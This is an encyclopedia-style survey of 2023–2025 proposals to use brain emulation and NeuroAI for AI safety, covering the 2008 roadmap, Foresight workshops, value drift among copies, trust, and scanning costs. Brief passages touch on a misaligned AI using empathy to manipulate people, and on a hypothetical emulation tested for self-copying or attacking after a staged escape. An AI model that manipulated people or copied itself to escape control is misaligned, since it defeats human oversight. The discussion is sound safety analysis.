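# Brain emulation and NeuroAI as proposals for AI safety, 2023–2025

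## Whole brain emulation and why it had been set aside

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed way of copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model, expecting it to behave as the brain did. No one has managed this for any animal. Between 2023 and 2025, a small group of neuroscientists, funders and AI safety researchers nonetheless again proposed using the human brain to make AI safer. Some wanted full emulations of people, while others had less ambitious aims, often under the label NeuroAI, which covers research that uses neuroscience to build or understand AI and research that uses AI to understand the brain.

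Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even when the neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. The idea is fairly old, and most people who worry about advanced AI had considered it and set it aside before 2023.

### What counts as an emulation

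The usual definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for the technology that two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote after a two-day workshop in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed to scan the structure of a particular brain and construct a software model "so faithful to the original" that it behaves in essentially the same way. They distinguished this from simulation, which reproduces a system's outward behavior but not the internal causes of that behavior.

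A footnote in the roadmap formally defines the difference between simulating a brain and emulating it. At time t, the brain has state x(t), input I and output O(t). A rule f determines its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a function g determines its output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F equals f up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the match cannot come merely from a well-chosen G.

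Requiring an emulation to behave exactly as the original brain does is too strict. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, so an excellent copy would still drift away from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a looser standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy may then do things the original did not do, as long as the original could have done them.

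Zanichelli and colleagues, who adopt the distinction, illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This matters for safety because the worry is mostly about how a system acts in situations that its training did not cover.

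A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses that join them, not an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom set out levels of success, the lowest of which are a parts list, a complete scan and a database combining the two. They did not count any of these as emulation, which begins at level 3 with a model that produces brain-like activity such as sleep and waking states. A level 4 model has the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. A level 5 model resembles one individual more than any other and has most of that individual's memories and skills. Higher levels concern whether the emulation could do a person's job, would be conscious, or would be the same person. The roadmap leaves those aside as hard to test. It also mentions "partial brain emulations", which cover only a subsystem or a small volume of the brain.

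Brain-inspired AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. Eth (2017) distinguished three routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Engineers might build it from the ground up, base it loosely on how the brain works, or emulate a particular person. Today's language models do not emulate brains. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings.

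### The bet in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation would require the ability to scan a brain, interpret the scan as a model, and run a very large model. Their central hypothesis was that none of this requires understanding how the brain as a whole produces thought. One would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, and intelligence would follow from running them. They acknowledged that some understanding of function is necessary, at least to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

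The hypothesis depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, meaning that the brain has some level of detail below which a simplified description is enough. Physicists can predict the large-scale behaviour of a laser without following every atom, but they cannot do the same for a turbulent fluid, where small disturbances continue to affect the large-scale flow. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that emulation is infeasible if the brain is like the fluid and has no such level.

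An informal poll at the 2007 workshop put the level of detail an emulation would probably need somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of each cell. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would have to represent complexes of proteins. The consensus was that scans would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which biological details matter as an unresolved question.

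In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom listed neuroscience, the economic effects of copyable brains, backup copies of people, and philosophy as reasons to take emulation seriously. They did not list AI safety, and they discussed AI mainly as a possible spin-off and as a competitor that might overtake emulation.

### Desirable but unrealistic

The safety argument combines alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and values people intend, with differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. If a mind copied from a person would be easier to trust than an AGI designed from scratch, it would be good to have the copy first. Steven Byrnes wrote in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that people concerned with AI risk, himself included, had traditionally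 considered this outcome "desirable but unrealistic". It was desirable because "we kinda know what we're getting". According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), most discussions also assumed that emulation was a long way off, while estimates for AGI ranged widely.

Another objection, besides distance, was that pursuing emulation could bring forward the AGI it was supposed to pre-empt. Byrnes expected that anyone trying to emulate a brain would come to understand its learning algorithms along the way, and that somebody would use them to build a brain-like AGI before the emulation was ready. Bostrom had made a similar forecast in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), writing that emulation work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI". This contradicts the roadmap's hypothesis that one can copy a brain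 without understanding it, and safety researchers had not agreed on which was right.

### The Human Brain Project and the worm

Emulation also had a poor public record. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, whose founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Many neuroscientists did not believe him. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) recounts what followed. In 2014 Markram and his two fellow executives cut much of the project's cognitive neuroscience, a network of 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The board disbanded the executive committee the next year. The project ran until September 2023 and received €607 million of a promised €1 billion, but it never simulated a whole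 human brain.

The project did produce useful science, including maps of around 200 brain regions and personalised brain models that surgeons are testing in epilepsy. A later expert review was favourable, though the account of it in *Independent expert report* comes from EBRAINS, which carries on the project's work. These results did little to improve the reputation of brain simulation. Foresight Institute called the project "credibility-damaging", and Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) describes a lingering stigma. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT, said in a talk covered by MIT's McGovern Institute that people in Silicon Valley "lean forward" when he mentions whole brain emulation, whereas in Boston he gets "suspicious looks".

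The other embarrassment was the failure to emulate *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete connectome of the worm in 1986, and a computer of that period could have run a model that small. In *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking At Progress On C. elgans*, Jeff Kaufman (2011) looked for the resulting emulation and found groups that had tried for a while and given up. He concluded that emulation in general was "probably hundreds of years" away.

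Two researchers answered him in the comments. Stephen Larson was coordinating OpenWorm, an open-source attempt to model the whole animal. David Dalrymple was starting a project at MIT that would use light to stimulate neurons in living worms and record the effects. He put the chance of a complete functional simulation at 76% by June 2014 and at 99.8% by the start of 2020. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021) reports that Dalrymple left his project in 2012, and that in 2015 Larson judged OpenWorm to be only 20 to 30% of the way to where it needed to be. The main obstacle, which Dalrymple had named at the outset, was that a connectome shows which neurons touch but not how they affect one another.

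The worm is the easiest case for emulation by number of neurons, and it remains unsolved, but the failure seems to reflect a shortage of data and money more than an obstacle in principle. Embodied models now reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still proposes the animal for "a first actual attempt" at building a brain model from the bottom up. Hardly anyone funded the work, and Dalrymple later said that $1 million in seed money would have kept his project alive. The worm is also hard to study because, as Schons points out, it thrashes about too quickly for current tracking methods. The best recordings capture about half its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. Still, the failure does show that a wiring diagram and a fast computer are far from enough for an emulation.

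### Interest that survived

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, still held an online workshop on emulation and AI safety on 16 March 2019. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises the discussion. Randal Koene, the foundation's founder, asked whether emulation would reduce the danger from AI by letting people keep pace with it, or would add to the danger. It might add to the danger because an emulated person with bad intentions might gain enormous power, or because the research might reveal the insight that AI builders lacked.

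His guests gave him little encouragement on the first point. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations that study existential risk, doubted that people could keep up with AI this way, and compared the effort to helping horses compete with cars. He also worried about emulations giving up part of their humanity for some advantage. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and preferred to engineer it. Sandberg and Koene were less worried about spillover. They reasoned that emulation depends on reproducing the low-level behaviour of neurons, so it need not reveal much about the algorithms of intelligence. The roadmap had offered the same hypothesis, which nobody at the workshop could test.

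"Digital people could make AI safer", a June 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the idea again. It treated emulation as a case of differential technology development and suggested that someone fund an organisation to speed it up. The post described itself as speculation and conceded that the necessary neuroscience might also advance AI.

### What changed in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after that post, and GPT-4 the following March. Many people began to expect AGI sooner. Lisa Thiergart, an alignment researcher who spoke at Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Dalrymple also spoke there, about how to approach uploading if AI was ten years away.

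Shorter AGI forecasts revived interest in emulation because they made it more urgent to find any alternative to unaligned AGI. People became more willing to ask whether money and organisation could make emulation arrive much sooner, a question Foresight Institute included in its announcement of the workshop. If AGI is five years away and emulation is still decades away, emulation will come too late to help. The institute's report made the strategy conditional on AGI timelines "not being ultra-short" and on a large speed-up in emulation being possible.

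Brain mapping had meanwhile become cheaper, partly because AI had taken over much of the tracing of neurons through stacks of microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of the original worm connectome at about $16,500 per neuron, against roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would still take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Schons, who went on to lead the 2025 report, remembers finding the idea of emulation absurd at the time. He now thinks that newer methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He took up the subject mainly to limit the risks of advanced AI, but the speed of AI development has since made him less sure that emulation would help.

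The main documents of the revival, by date:

- **April 2023:** Byrnes publishes *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, an essay on brain mapping and the risk of catastrophe from AI.
- **May 2023:** Foresight Institute holds its workshop on emulation and AI safety near Oxford, and publishes a report later in the year.
- **2024:** Foresight Institute reports on a further workshop.
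- **November 2024:** *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a research roadmap, appears.
- **October 2025:** Zanichelli and colleagues publish the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field.

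## The argument that software minds copied from people would be safer

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, held three workshops between 2023 and 2025 on whether neurotechnology could reduce the danger from AI. Much of the safety argument for emulation took its current form at these workshops.

### The workshops

Allison Duettmann, the institute's chief executive, and Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, chaired the first workshop in Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May 2023. About thirty people came, mostly from neuroscience, neurotechnology, AI and AI safety. They included Dalrymple, Koene, Thiergart, Jan Kirchner of OpenAI and Robin Hanson, an economist who has written a book about a society of emulations. In an informal survey, attendees disagreed about when AGI would arrive but tended to think an early arrival was plausible.

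After the talks, the participants formed groups, drafted projects and voted for the most promising. Foresight Institute gave the top three $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The winners planned to survey methods for scanning brain tissue. The runners-up wanted to find the simplest set of neurons that holds a memory, emulate it, and check that the memory had survived. The third-place group planned to map how brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or write signals to it, might help with alignment. None of the three projects would have tested whether an emulation keeps a person's values.

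Duettmann and Sandberg also chaired the second workshop, in Berkeley on 21 and 22 May 2024. About sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders attended. They listened to three rounds of talks, voted on the approaches, and then formed groups to work out costs, risks and a project for each (Rao 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*). More people from AI safety took part this time, including Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

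The institute invited another sixty people to San Francisco in 2025. Duettmann gave the introduction, and the speakers included Ed Boyden, whose laboratory develops tools for mapping brains, and Viren Jain of Google Research. According to Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop*, the guests also included Matthew Botvinick of Anthropic and staff of the implant companies Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics. Guests could repeat what they had heard in the discussions, but not who had said it. At the end, they pitched projects for grants. The invitation, *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop*, advertised $5 million a year in research grants and a $1 million prize for low-fidelity emulation.

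In 2023 Foresight Institute described emulation as a way to get software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". In its 2025 invitation, the institute presented neurotechnology more modestly, as a source of tools for collaborating or competing with AI and of ideas for building AGI that is more like a person.

### The premises

The workshop reports do not set the argument out formally, but it needs three premises:

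1. A sufficiently faithful copy of a person inherits that person's values, so nobody has to specify human values or train them into a machine.
2. Such copies can do something that lowers the danger from AI. They might oversee AI systems, do alignment research, or fill the economic role that AGI would otherwise fill.
3. Researchers can have the copies ready in time to make a difference.

If all three hold, speeding up emulation is a good example of differential technology development.

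The inheritance premise makes emulation attractive as a safety measure. Nobody knows how to write down what people value in a form that a machine could follow, so AI developers train their systems on examples and feedback. A system trained this way may learn something that only resembles the intended values. Under the premise, a copied person would have human values without this training. One of the Berkeley groups, which was planning a new edition of the 2008 roadmap, thought emulation could produce superhuman entities that are "aligned by default".

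The three uses make different demands on an emulation. For oversight, Foresight Institute suggested new ways to supply the human feedback that AI developers rely on. Currently, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. Copies of a trusted person could presumably rate many more answers than the original. A fairly small number of copies might be enough. Each would need to work only in short sessions, whereas an emulated alignment researcher would have to learn and stay sane for months.

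Replacing AGI in the economy would require huge numbers of cheap emulations. Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, argued in Oxfordshire that an emulation must cost no more than an AGI that does the same work, including the cost of both imaging the brain and running the copy. Otherwise employers would choose the AGI. An emulation could therefore be good and cheap enough to oversee AI without affecting demand for it.

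The institute's 2023 conditions about AGI's arrival and the pace of emulation state premise 3 in more detail. Its report added a third condition, that speeding up emulation must not introduce other risks or ethical concerns. None of the three concerns premise 1, which the institute treated as a settled benefit of the technology, although the rest of the argument depends on it.

### Four pathways

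By 2024 the participants were considering more than the full copying of brains. Rao sorts their proposals into four pathways and gives the benefits and risks that the participants saw in each:

| Pathway | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity emulation | Solves alignment if the copy is faithful enough; helps researchers study the neurobiology of social behaviour; keeps people competitive with AI; helps against other existential risks | Very difficult; may take longer than short AGI timelines (5–20 years); first versions will lack full complexity; unknown pace of progress; partial results may influence AGI development |
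| Low-fidelity emulation | Human-like, aligned AGI; easy to modify and compatible with current AI methods; can correct a high-fidelity emulation; easier to interpret; feasible on shorter timelines | Too little data; unreliable in situations outside the data; people or AGIs could abuse the data and models; harder to test for suffering |
| Brain-computer interfaces and intelligence enhancement | Smarter people have a better chance of solving alignment; speeds up the other pathways | Smarter people could also build unsafe AGI sooner; concentration of power; value drift; damage to mental health |
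| Prosocial AI | Solves alignment while making AI more capable; makes AI more like people and likelier to like them; speeds up other alignment work | May not fail safely; an AI could understand feelings without sharing them; developers may not adopt it |

High-fidelity emulation starts from a detailed scan of a brain's structure. The participants reasoned that this method solves alignment because a human reproduced at high enough fidelity is aligned with humans. Their example was a "singleton" (a single agent or group with no serious rivals) made up of emulations able to compete with AGI. This plan is much more ambitious than having emulations check the work of AI systems. Someone else might catch a flaw in an overseer's values, but nobody could correct a singleton.

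Low-fidelity emulation trains a model on recordings of brain activity and behaviour without copying the brain's full structure. The participants expected it to be faster and cheaper, but it gives less reason to expect that the model will inherit the person's values. A structural copy should act like the person in a new situation because it uses the same mechanism, whereas a trained model has only been fitted to past situations. The language model trained on a diary has the same problem. The Berkeley group on high-fidelity emulation considered its own approach safer, but thought that combining the two could help.

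The third pathway would make people more capable instead of copying them. The Berkeley group considered editing the genes of embryos, gene therapy for adults, and implants that add connections within the brain or extend the cortex. It thought people might need to be smarter to solve alignment at all, but acknowledged that smarter people could also build unaligned AGI faster. The group estimated that a first edited baby could be born within five years, but the child would need around two decades to become a researcher. Kirchner warned that people might still be at risk from AI even if they were directly connected to it. Rao called the pathway expensive, slow and high-risk as an answer to AGI.

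Prosocial AI would build principles of human social behaviour into ordinary AI systems. Diogo de Lucena of AE Studio, a software company, presented networks that model their own attention, based on a theory that people use the same mechanism to model their own attention and that of others. The networks became simpler, which could make them easier for other agents to predict and perhaps more cooperative. A working group wanted to combine such agents with agents that must protect their own internal balance, and to test whether the resulting agents avoid harming people. It estimated that the work would take three years and an initial $1 million. The group hoped for a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safety work would improve an AI's abilities instead of reducing them. It also worried that a misaligned AI could misuse empathy by using its knowledge of people's feelings to manipulate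 them.

### How much of a person has to be copied

Under the inheritance premise, a copy has the values of the one person copied. A perfect copy of a cruel person would be cruel, which is why Koene worried in 2019 about emulated people with bad intentions. Proponents can reply that one would choose the person carefully, and that the range of human character is at least familiar, which is why Byrnes found emulation desirable. But early copies will be imperfect, and the reply assumes that they would still fall within the human range.

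Some people reason well but care little about others, and the Berkeley group on prosocial AI likewise distinguished understanding a feeling from sharing it. An emulation project could therefore reproduce a person's intelligence before it reproduced their decency, and tests of ability would not reveal that the decency was missing.

Character also seems sensitive to chemical details that a coarse model might leave out. Antidepressants change how people respond emotionally, sedatives such as benzodiazepines interfere with forming memories, and lack of sleep affects mood and judgement. Yet many people who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still speak and reason. The comparison is only suggestive, but a rough emulation might be coherent and intelligent while having an altered personality, somewhat like a person who is permanently drugged.

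Some of the relevant signals may not travel through synapses. Barry Bentley, who spoke in Oxfordshire, described recordings from *C. elegans* in which only about 1% of the pairs of neurons with correlated activity shared a synapse. Indirect routes through several synapses may explain some of the other correlations, but Bentley took the result as evidence that neurons also influence one another in ways a wiring diagram does not show. The chemicals involved in mood and motivation act partly in this way.

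How long a copy has to stay faithful also matters. Neurons exchange signals within milliseconds, while the changes that underlie learning take minutes to weeks and are much less well understood. A model that reproduced the signals but kept every connection fixed might behave like the original for a minute or so, but it could not form a lasting memory or develop a new idea. If engineers added learning rules that were slightly wrong, the emulation might start out as the right person and gradually become someone else. Filling gaps with machine learning would also introduce behaviour that came from the training and not from the person.

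How accurate the emulation must be therefore depends on the job. An emulation that lasts a few minutes might rate an AI system's answers, but language models can already do this cheaply. The jobs that most need a trusted human mind, such as long research projects and crisis decisions, require an emulation that stays the same person for months.

Proponents answer that researchers can check fidelity in stages. In Berkeley, Koene proposed starting with simple systems that researchers already understand and moving on to harder ones as the methods improve. He eventually wants a model of a particular animal that reproduces one of that animal's memories. The participants also suggested using recordings from a living brain to correct an emulation built from a scan. Catalin Mitelut, a neuroscientist with a Foresight Institute grant, is modelling rodent behaviour and planned to examine how well his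 models capture reward and value, and to look for inputs that make them fail.

Checking in stages is sensible, and Mitelut's work comes closest to testing the inheritance premise directly. Human values would still be much harder to check than a memory. A remembered event gives researchers something definite to compare, but a person's values show up in choices across many situations, including some the person never faced. With current methods, a high-fidelity scan also destroys the brain, so researchers could not ask the original person what they would have done.

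### Drift under copying and selection

Maria Avramidou, then at the University of Oxford, argued at the Berkeley workshop that even if the first emulations are faithful and have good values, the values of a population of emulations could change over time. She agreed that a successful emulation should begin with the values of a biological human, so nobody would need to specify them.

Her argument applies evolutionary theory to minds that can be copied. Natural selection requires entities that copy themselves, differences between them, and a link between those differences and how many copies are made. Emulations would meet all three conditions. People differ, copies of the same person would have different experiences, and someone would have to decide which ones to copy again. Traits that led to more copying would spread whether or not anyone approved of them.

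A small calculation, which is not Avramidou's, shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that 1 in 100 emulations is an eager worker, happy to give up rest and friendship for work, and that in every round of copying employers make 10% more copies of each eager worker than of each other emulation. After n rounds, the ratio of eager workers to everyone else is (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ. It passes 1 after 49 rounds, or about four years if employers make copies once a month. After eight years, eager workers make up around 99% of the population. The population's values are then very different from those of the people it came from, even though no individual emulation has changed its mind.

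Hanson's forecast resembles this example. He expects most emulations to be copies of the most productive people, working long hours for subsistence wages. He does not think this world would be bad overall, since the emulations would be free of hunger, pain and disease. But competition would determine who gets copied, and the traits that win contracts are not necessarily the ones that made the original people trustworthy.

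Avramidou did not think harmful drift was inevitable, because which traits spread depends on the environment, and people can shape that. She wanted researchers to consider what incentives emulations would have to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves or cooperate with humans, and how humans could benefit as a side effect. A rule limiting copying, for example, would weaken the selection. Drift is not unique to emulations, since human values have always changed from one generation to the next. But software could go through many rounds of copying within one human generation, leaving institutions less time to notice and respond.

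Drift is a bigger problem for some uses of emulation than for others. A small, closely managed group of overseers could work without repeated rounds of competitive copying. But emulations that replaced AGI across the economy would have to compete on cost, and any group that restricted copying to preserve its values would be at a disadvantage.

### Whether a copied person could be trusted

Even a perfect copy of a decent person would be in a situation no decent person has faced. Most people live among others of roughly equal power, who can object to what they do and stop them if necessary. An upload that could think faster than anyone else, copy itself and edit its own mind would face fewer such checks. It would also be cut off from ordinary human life. People sometimes behave badly after gaining far less power than such an upload would have.

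An emulation could also damage its own values by accident while trying to make itself more intelligent, and it might not be able to tell afterwards. The effects of drugs on the mind are already hard to predict, and making a mind much smarter would change it more than any drug does. Familiarity with human character would become less useful as the emulation became less like the person it was copied from.

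Proponents who accept these dangers usually answer that unaligned AGI would be worse. They would also add safeguards, such as saving a copy before each change and asking others to approve the change. This answer is reasonable if the choice is between an emulated person and an AGI that nobody can control. It is less convincing if AI developers can make their own systems reasonably safe, because a copied person might then be no more trustworthy than an AI system.

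It is not obvious that an emulated brain would be safer than a language model. Developers can inspect some of what happens inside a language model, run it through a very large number of tests, and retrain it when it fails. They also choose what it learns and how it is built, which they would not have done for an emulated brain. Nobody can currently read a person's intentions from the activity of their neurons. People are also not especially reliable, and organisations rarely give one person unchecked control over anything important.

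Researchers could study an emulation, like an AI system, far more closely than any living person. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault pointed out that researchers working with a virtual brain can observe its entire state, repeat an experiment exactly, and remove a part to see what changes. But the study of language models has shown that researchers can record everything in a system without understanding it.

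The strongest evidence that an emulation would be safer is the long record of human behaviour. People know a great deal about how humans respond to temptation, fear and loyalty, and much less about how an AI system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. But nearly all of that record comes from people with bodies and ordinary lifespans who could not copy themselves. It supports trusting a faithful emulation with limited powers and familiar work, but is much weaker evidence about an emulation that has made itself superhuman.

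### What the copies would be owed

In Oxfordshire, Robert Long, a philosopher then at the Center for AI Safety, raised a different problem. People may need to make AI go well for AI systems as well as for humans. It is hard to tell whether most AI systems have interests that matter morally. Long presented emulation as an easy case, since an emulated person would be so similar to a human that people could regard it as conscious and deserving of moral consideration.

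Only people who think that the right computation produces experience on any hardware can easily conclude that an emulation would be conscious. Someone who believes that consciousness requires living tissue would disagree. Still, the reasons for expecting a copy to inherit a person's values are also reasons for taking its welfare seriously, because both depend on how much of the person survives the copying. Anyone who expects the copy to inherit those values but dismisses its welfare must think that it could care about things as a person does without experiencing anything.

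Foresight Institute's 2023 report mentions some ways emulation could harm emulated minds. An upload might fail and leave a damaged mind, someone might break into the system and read a person's private thoughts, or owners might mistreat conscious emulations. Researchers would also have to decide how to treat virtual laboratory animals.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that trying to make such a mind safe is likely to wrong it. Their example is Emma, an emulation created in 2080 by a fictional company, OpenMind. OpenMind combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers, and Emma begins as a rough average of them with little coherent thought. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mental life resembles a dream or psychosis. She needs the equivalent of about another million years to become coherent.

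OpenMind then begins its safety tests. It makes Emma believe she has escaped into the real world and watches whether she will copy herself or attack her enemies. Whenever she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tries again. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive, and teaches her to avoid reflecting on her own values. This stage lasts about ten million subjective years for Emma and just under two years for the engineers. Testing a whole population of her copies takes another ten billion subjective years.

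Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys unwanted versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and keeps her under surveillance. It also exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. The list may be incomplete, since a mind so unlike a human one might suffer in ways humans cannot imagine. Bradley and Saad argue that a developer would have to avoid or justify each of these wrongs. They do not predict that real emulations will have lives like Emma's or claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

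Bradley and Saad consider several defences. OpenMind could give Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall. They reply that companies would have little incentive to do this, that a benefit does not usually cancel a wrong, and that making a later copy happy does nothing for the earlier copies that OpenMind deleted. OpenMind could also claim that a less scrupulous competitor would treat emulations even worse. But if every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race that each used as an excuse.

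Consent does not solve the problem either. Emma cannot agree to the process that first makes her able to agree. She cannot give informed consent while OpenMind is deceiving her, and OpenMind has shaped the mind that would consent. OpenMind could try to create a mind that wants to serve from the beginning, but it has to train Emma because it does not know how to specify her values in advance.

The example applies only partly to the workshop proposals, because Emma is a composite of thousands of people and much of what happens to her happens because she did not inherit anyone's values intact. A faithful copy of one informed volunteer would start as a coherent adult and would not need millions of years of correction. The volunteer could also agree to the project beforehand, but it is hard to say whether that agreement would bind the copy, who would have to live with the consequences and might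 change its mind on waking.

Some of the wrongs would still occur. The copy's creators would have to test it to know whether it was faithful, and the most informative tests would involve observing it when it thinks it is alone. They would probably confine it until they were satisfied, and they might delete versions that failed. They could avoid most of this by trusting the copy from the start, but then its safety would depend entirely on the inheritance premise.

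Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating minds that merit moral consideration until they have resolved these problems. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with rushing to develop emulation before AGI.

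## High-fidelity emulation: from a scanned brain to a running model

High-fidelity emulation requires scanning a brain and then working out from the scan how every cell and synapse behaves, which Koene calls the "translation challenge". Scanning has improved a great deal since the 2008 roadmap, but translation has improved much less.

### Six steps

The process has six steps, and each can fail in its own way:

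| Step | Input | Output | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | A living brain, ideally after researchers have recorded its activity | Chemically fixed tissue | Activity that nobody recorded beforehand is lost |
| Image | Thin slices or swollen tissue | A stack of images covering the whole brain | Too slow at the resolution needed, or too little molecular information |
| Trace and proofread | The images | A connectome | Software splits one neuron in two or merges two into one |
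| Infer behaviour | The connectome, with any molecular labels and recordings | Electrical and chemical properties for each cell and synapse | Many different settings fit the same data |
| Simulate | A model with those properties | Activity over time, ideally controlling a body | Too little memory and too slow a connection between chips |
| Validate | The model, and measurements that its builders did not use | A measure of the model's error | Few suitable measurements and no agreed test |

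Preservation kills the brain, so a laboratory must record its activity first, and can record only the neurons that light or electrodes can reach. It can then spend years imaging the fixed tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore regard a complete mammalian connectome as difficult but possible, and expect complete recordings of a mammal's neurons to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future, so an emulation of a person would have to rely mostly on the brain's structure rather than on recordings of its activity.

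### Three ways to image a brain

Nearly all connectomes that show individual synapses come from electron microscopy. Technicians cut the fixed tissue into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one. The images are sharp, but they show little about which chemicals a synapse uses or which receptors bind them.

Expansion microscopy swells tissue with a gel so that a light microscope can pick out details that would otherwise be too small. It also leaves many proteins in place, so researchers can attach fluorescent labels to them. Logan Collins, a researcher at Washington University, proposes imaging swollen tissue with X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces extremely bright beams. Because X-rays pass through thick samples, the tissue would need much less slicing.

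| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy with labels | Expansion X-ray microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Shows individual synapses | About 20 nanometres across in mouse cortex | About 75 nanometres in Collins's example |
| Speed | 20 microscopes for about five years to image a mouse brain | Whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopy, but at lower resolution | Proposed: a human brain in about a year on one X-ray beamline |
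| Claimed cost | $200–300 million to image a mouse brain | No whole-brain figure; may become cheaper at mammalian scale | $10–20 million to build the beamline |

The electron microscopy figures for the mouse come from the Wellcome Trust, as reported by Schons. The X-ray figures are for a proposal, and in 2024 Collins was still just beginning work on small samples with a grant from Foresight Institute.

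By a rough calculation, the X-ray beamline would have to record 90 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) every second to image a human brain in a year. Collins's example uses voxels 300 nanometres wide in tissue expanded fourfold, which corresponds to 75 nanometres in the original brain. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ voxels of that size.

Even then the resolution would be much coarser than the 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres that the 2007 workshop called for. Collins acknowledged that tracing neurons might require smaller voxels, better contrast and more time. Reducing the voxels to 20 nanometres would multiply their number by 53, so a beamline imaging voxels at the same rate would need 53 years. Foresight Institute also reports that his talk gave a figure of ten seconds for a human brain. That contradicts the one-year estimate and probably refers to a much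 smaller sample.

The images take up a lot of storage, whichever method produces them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a mouse brain imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction would fill about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. The best compression methods shrink such data by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave 16 to 22 exabytes for one human brain.

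### Tracing a mouse brain

Tracing has become much faster, though people still have to correct the software's mistakes. In 2018, Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 11.2 hours per neuron to trace a small sample from a fly. By 2021, FlyWire, a project to map the whole brain of an adult female fly, had cut proofreading to 19 minutes per neuron. The project eventually took 33 person-years to proofread about 140,000 neurons.

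A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. If each took as long to proofread as a fly neuron, the whole mouse brain would take 33 × 500 = 16,500 person-years. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, that would cost $1.65 billion.

This estimate is probably too low, because mouse neurons are much larger and have more complicated shapes. A mouse brain takes up about 440 cubic millimetres and a fly brain 0.04, a ratio of 11,000. Scaling by volume instead gives 363,000 person-years of proofreading, at a cost of about $36 billion. The Wellcome Trust's estimate of $7–21 billion lies between the two results.

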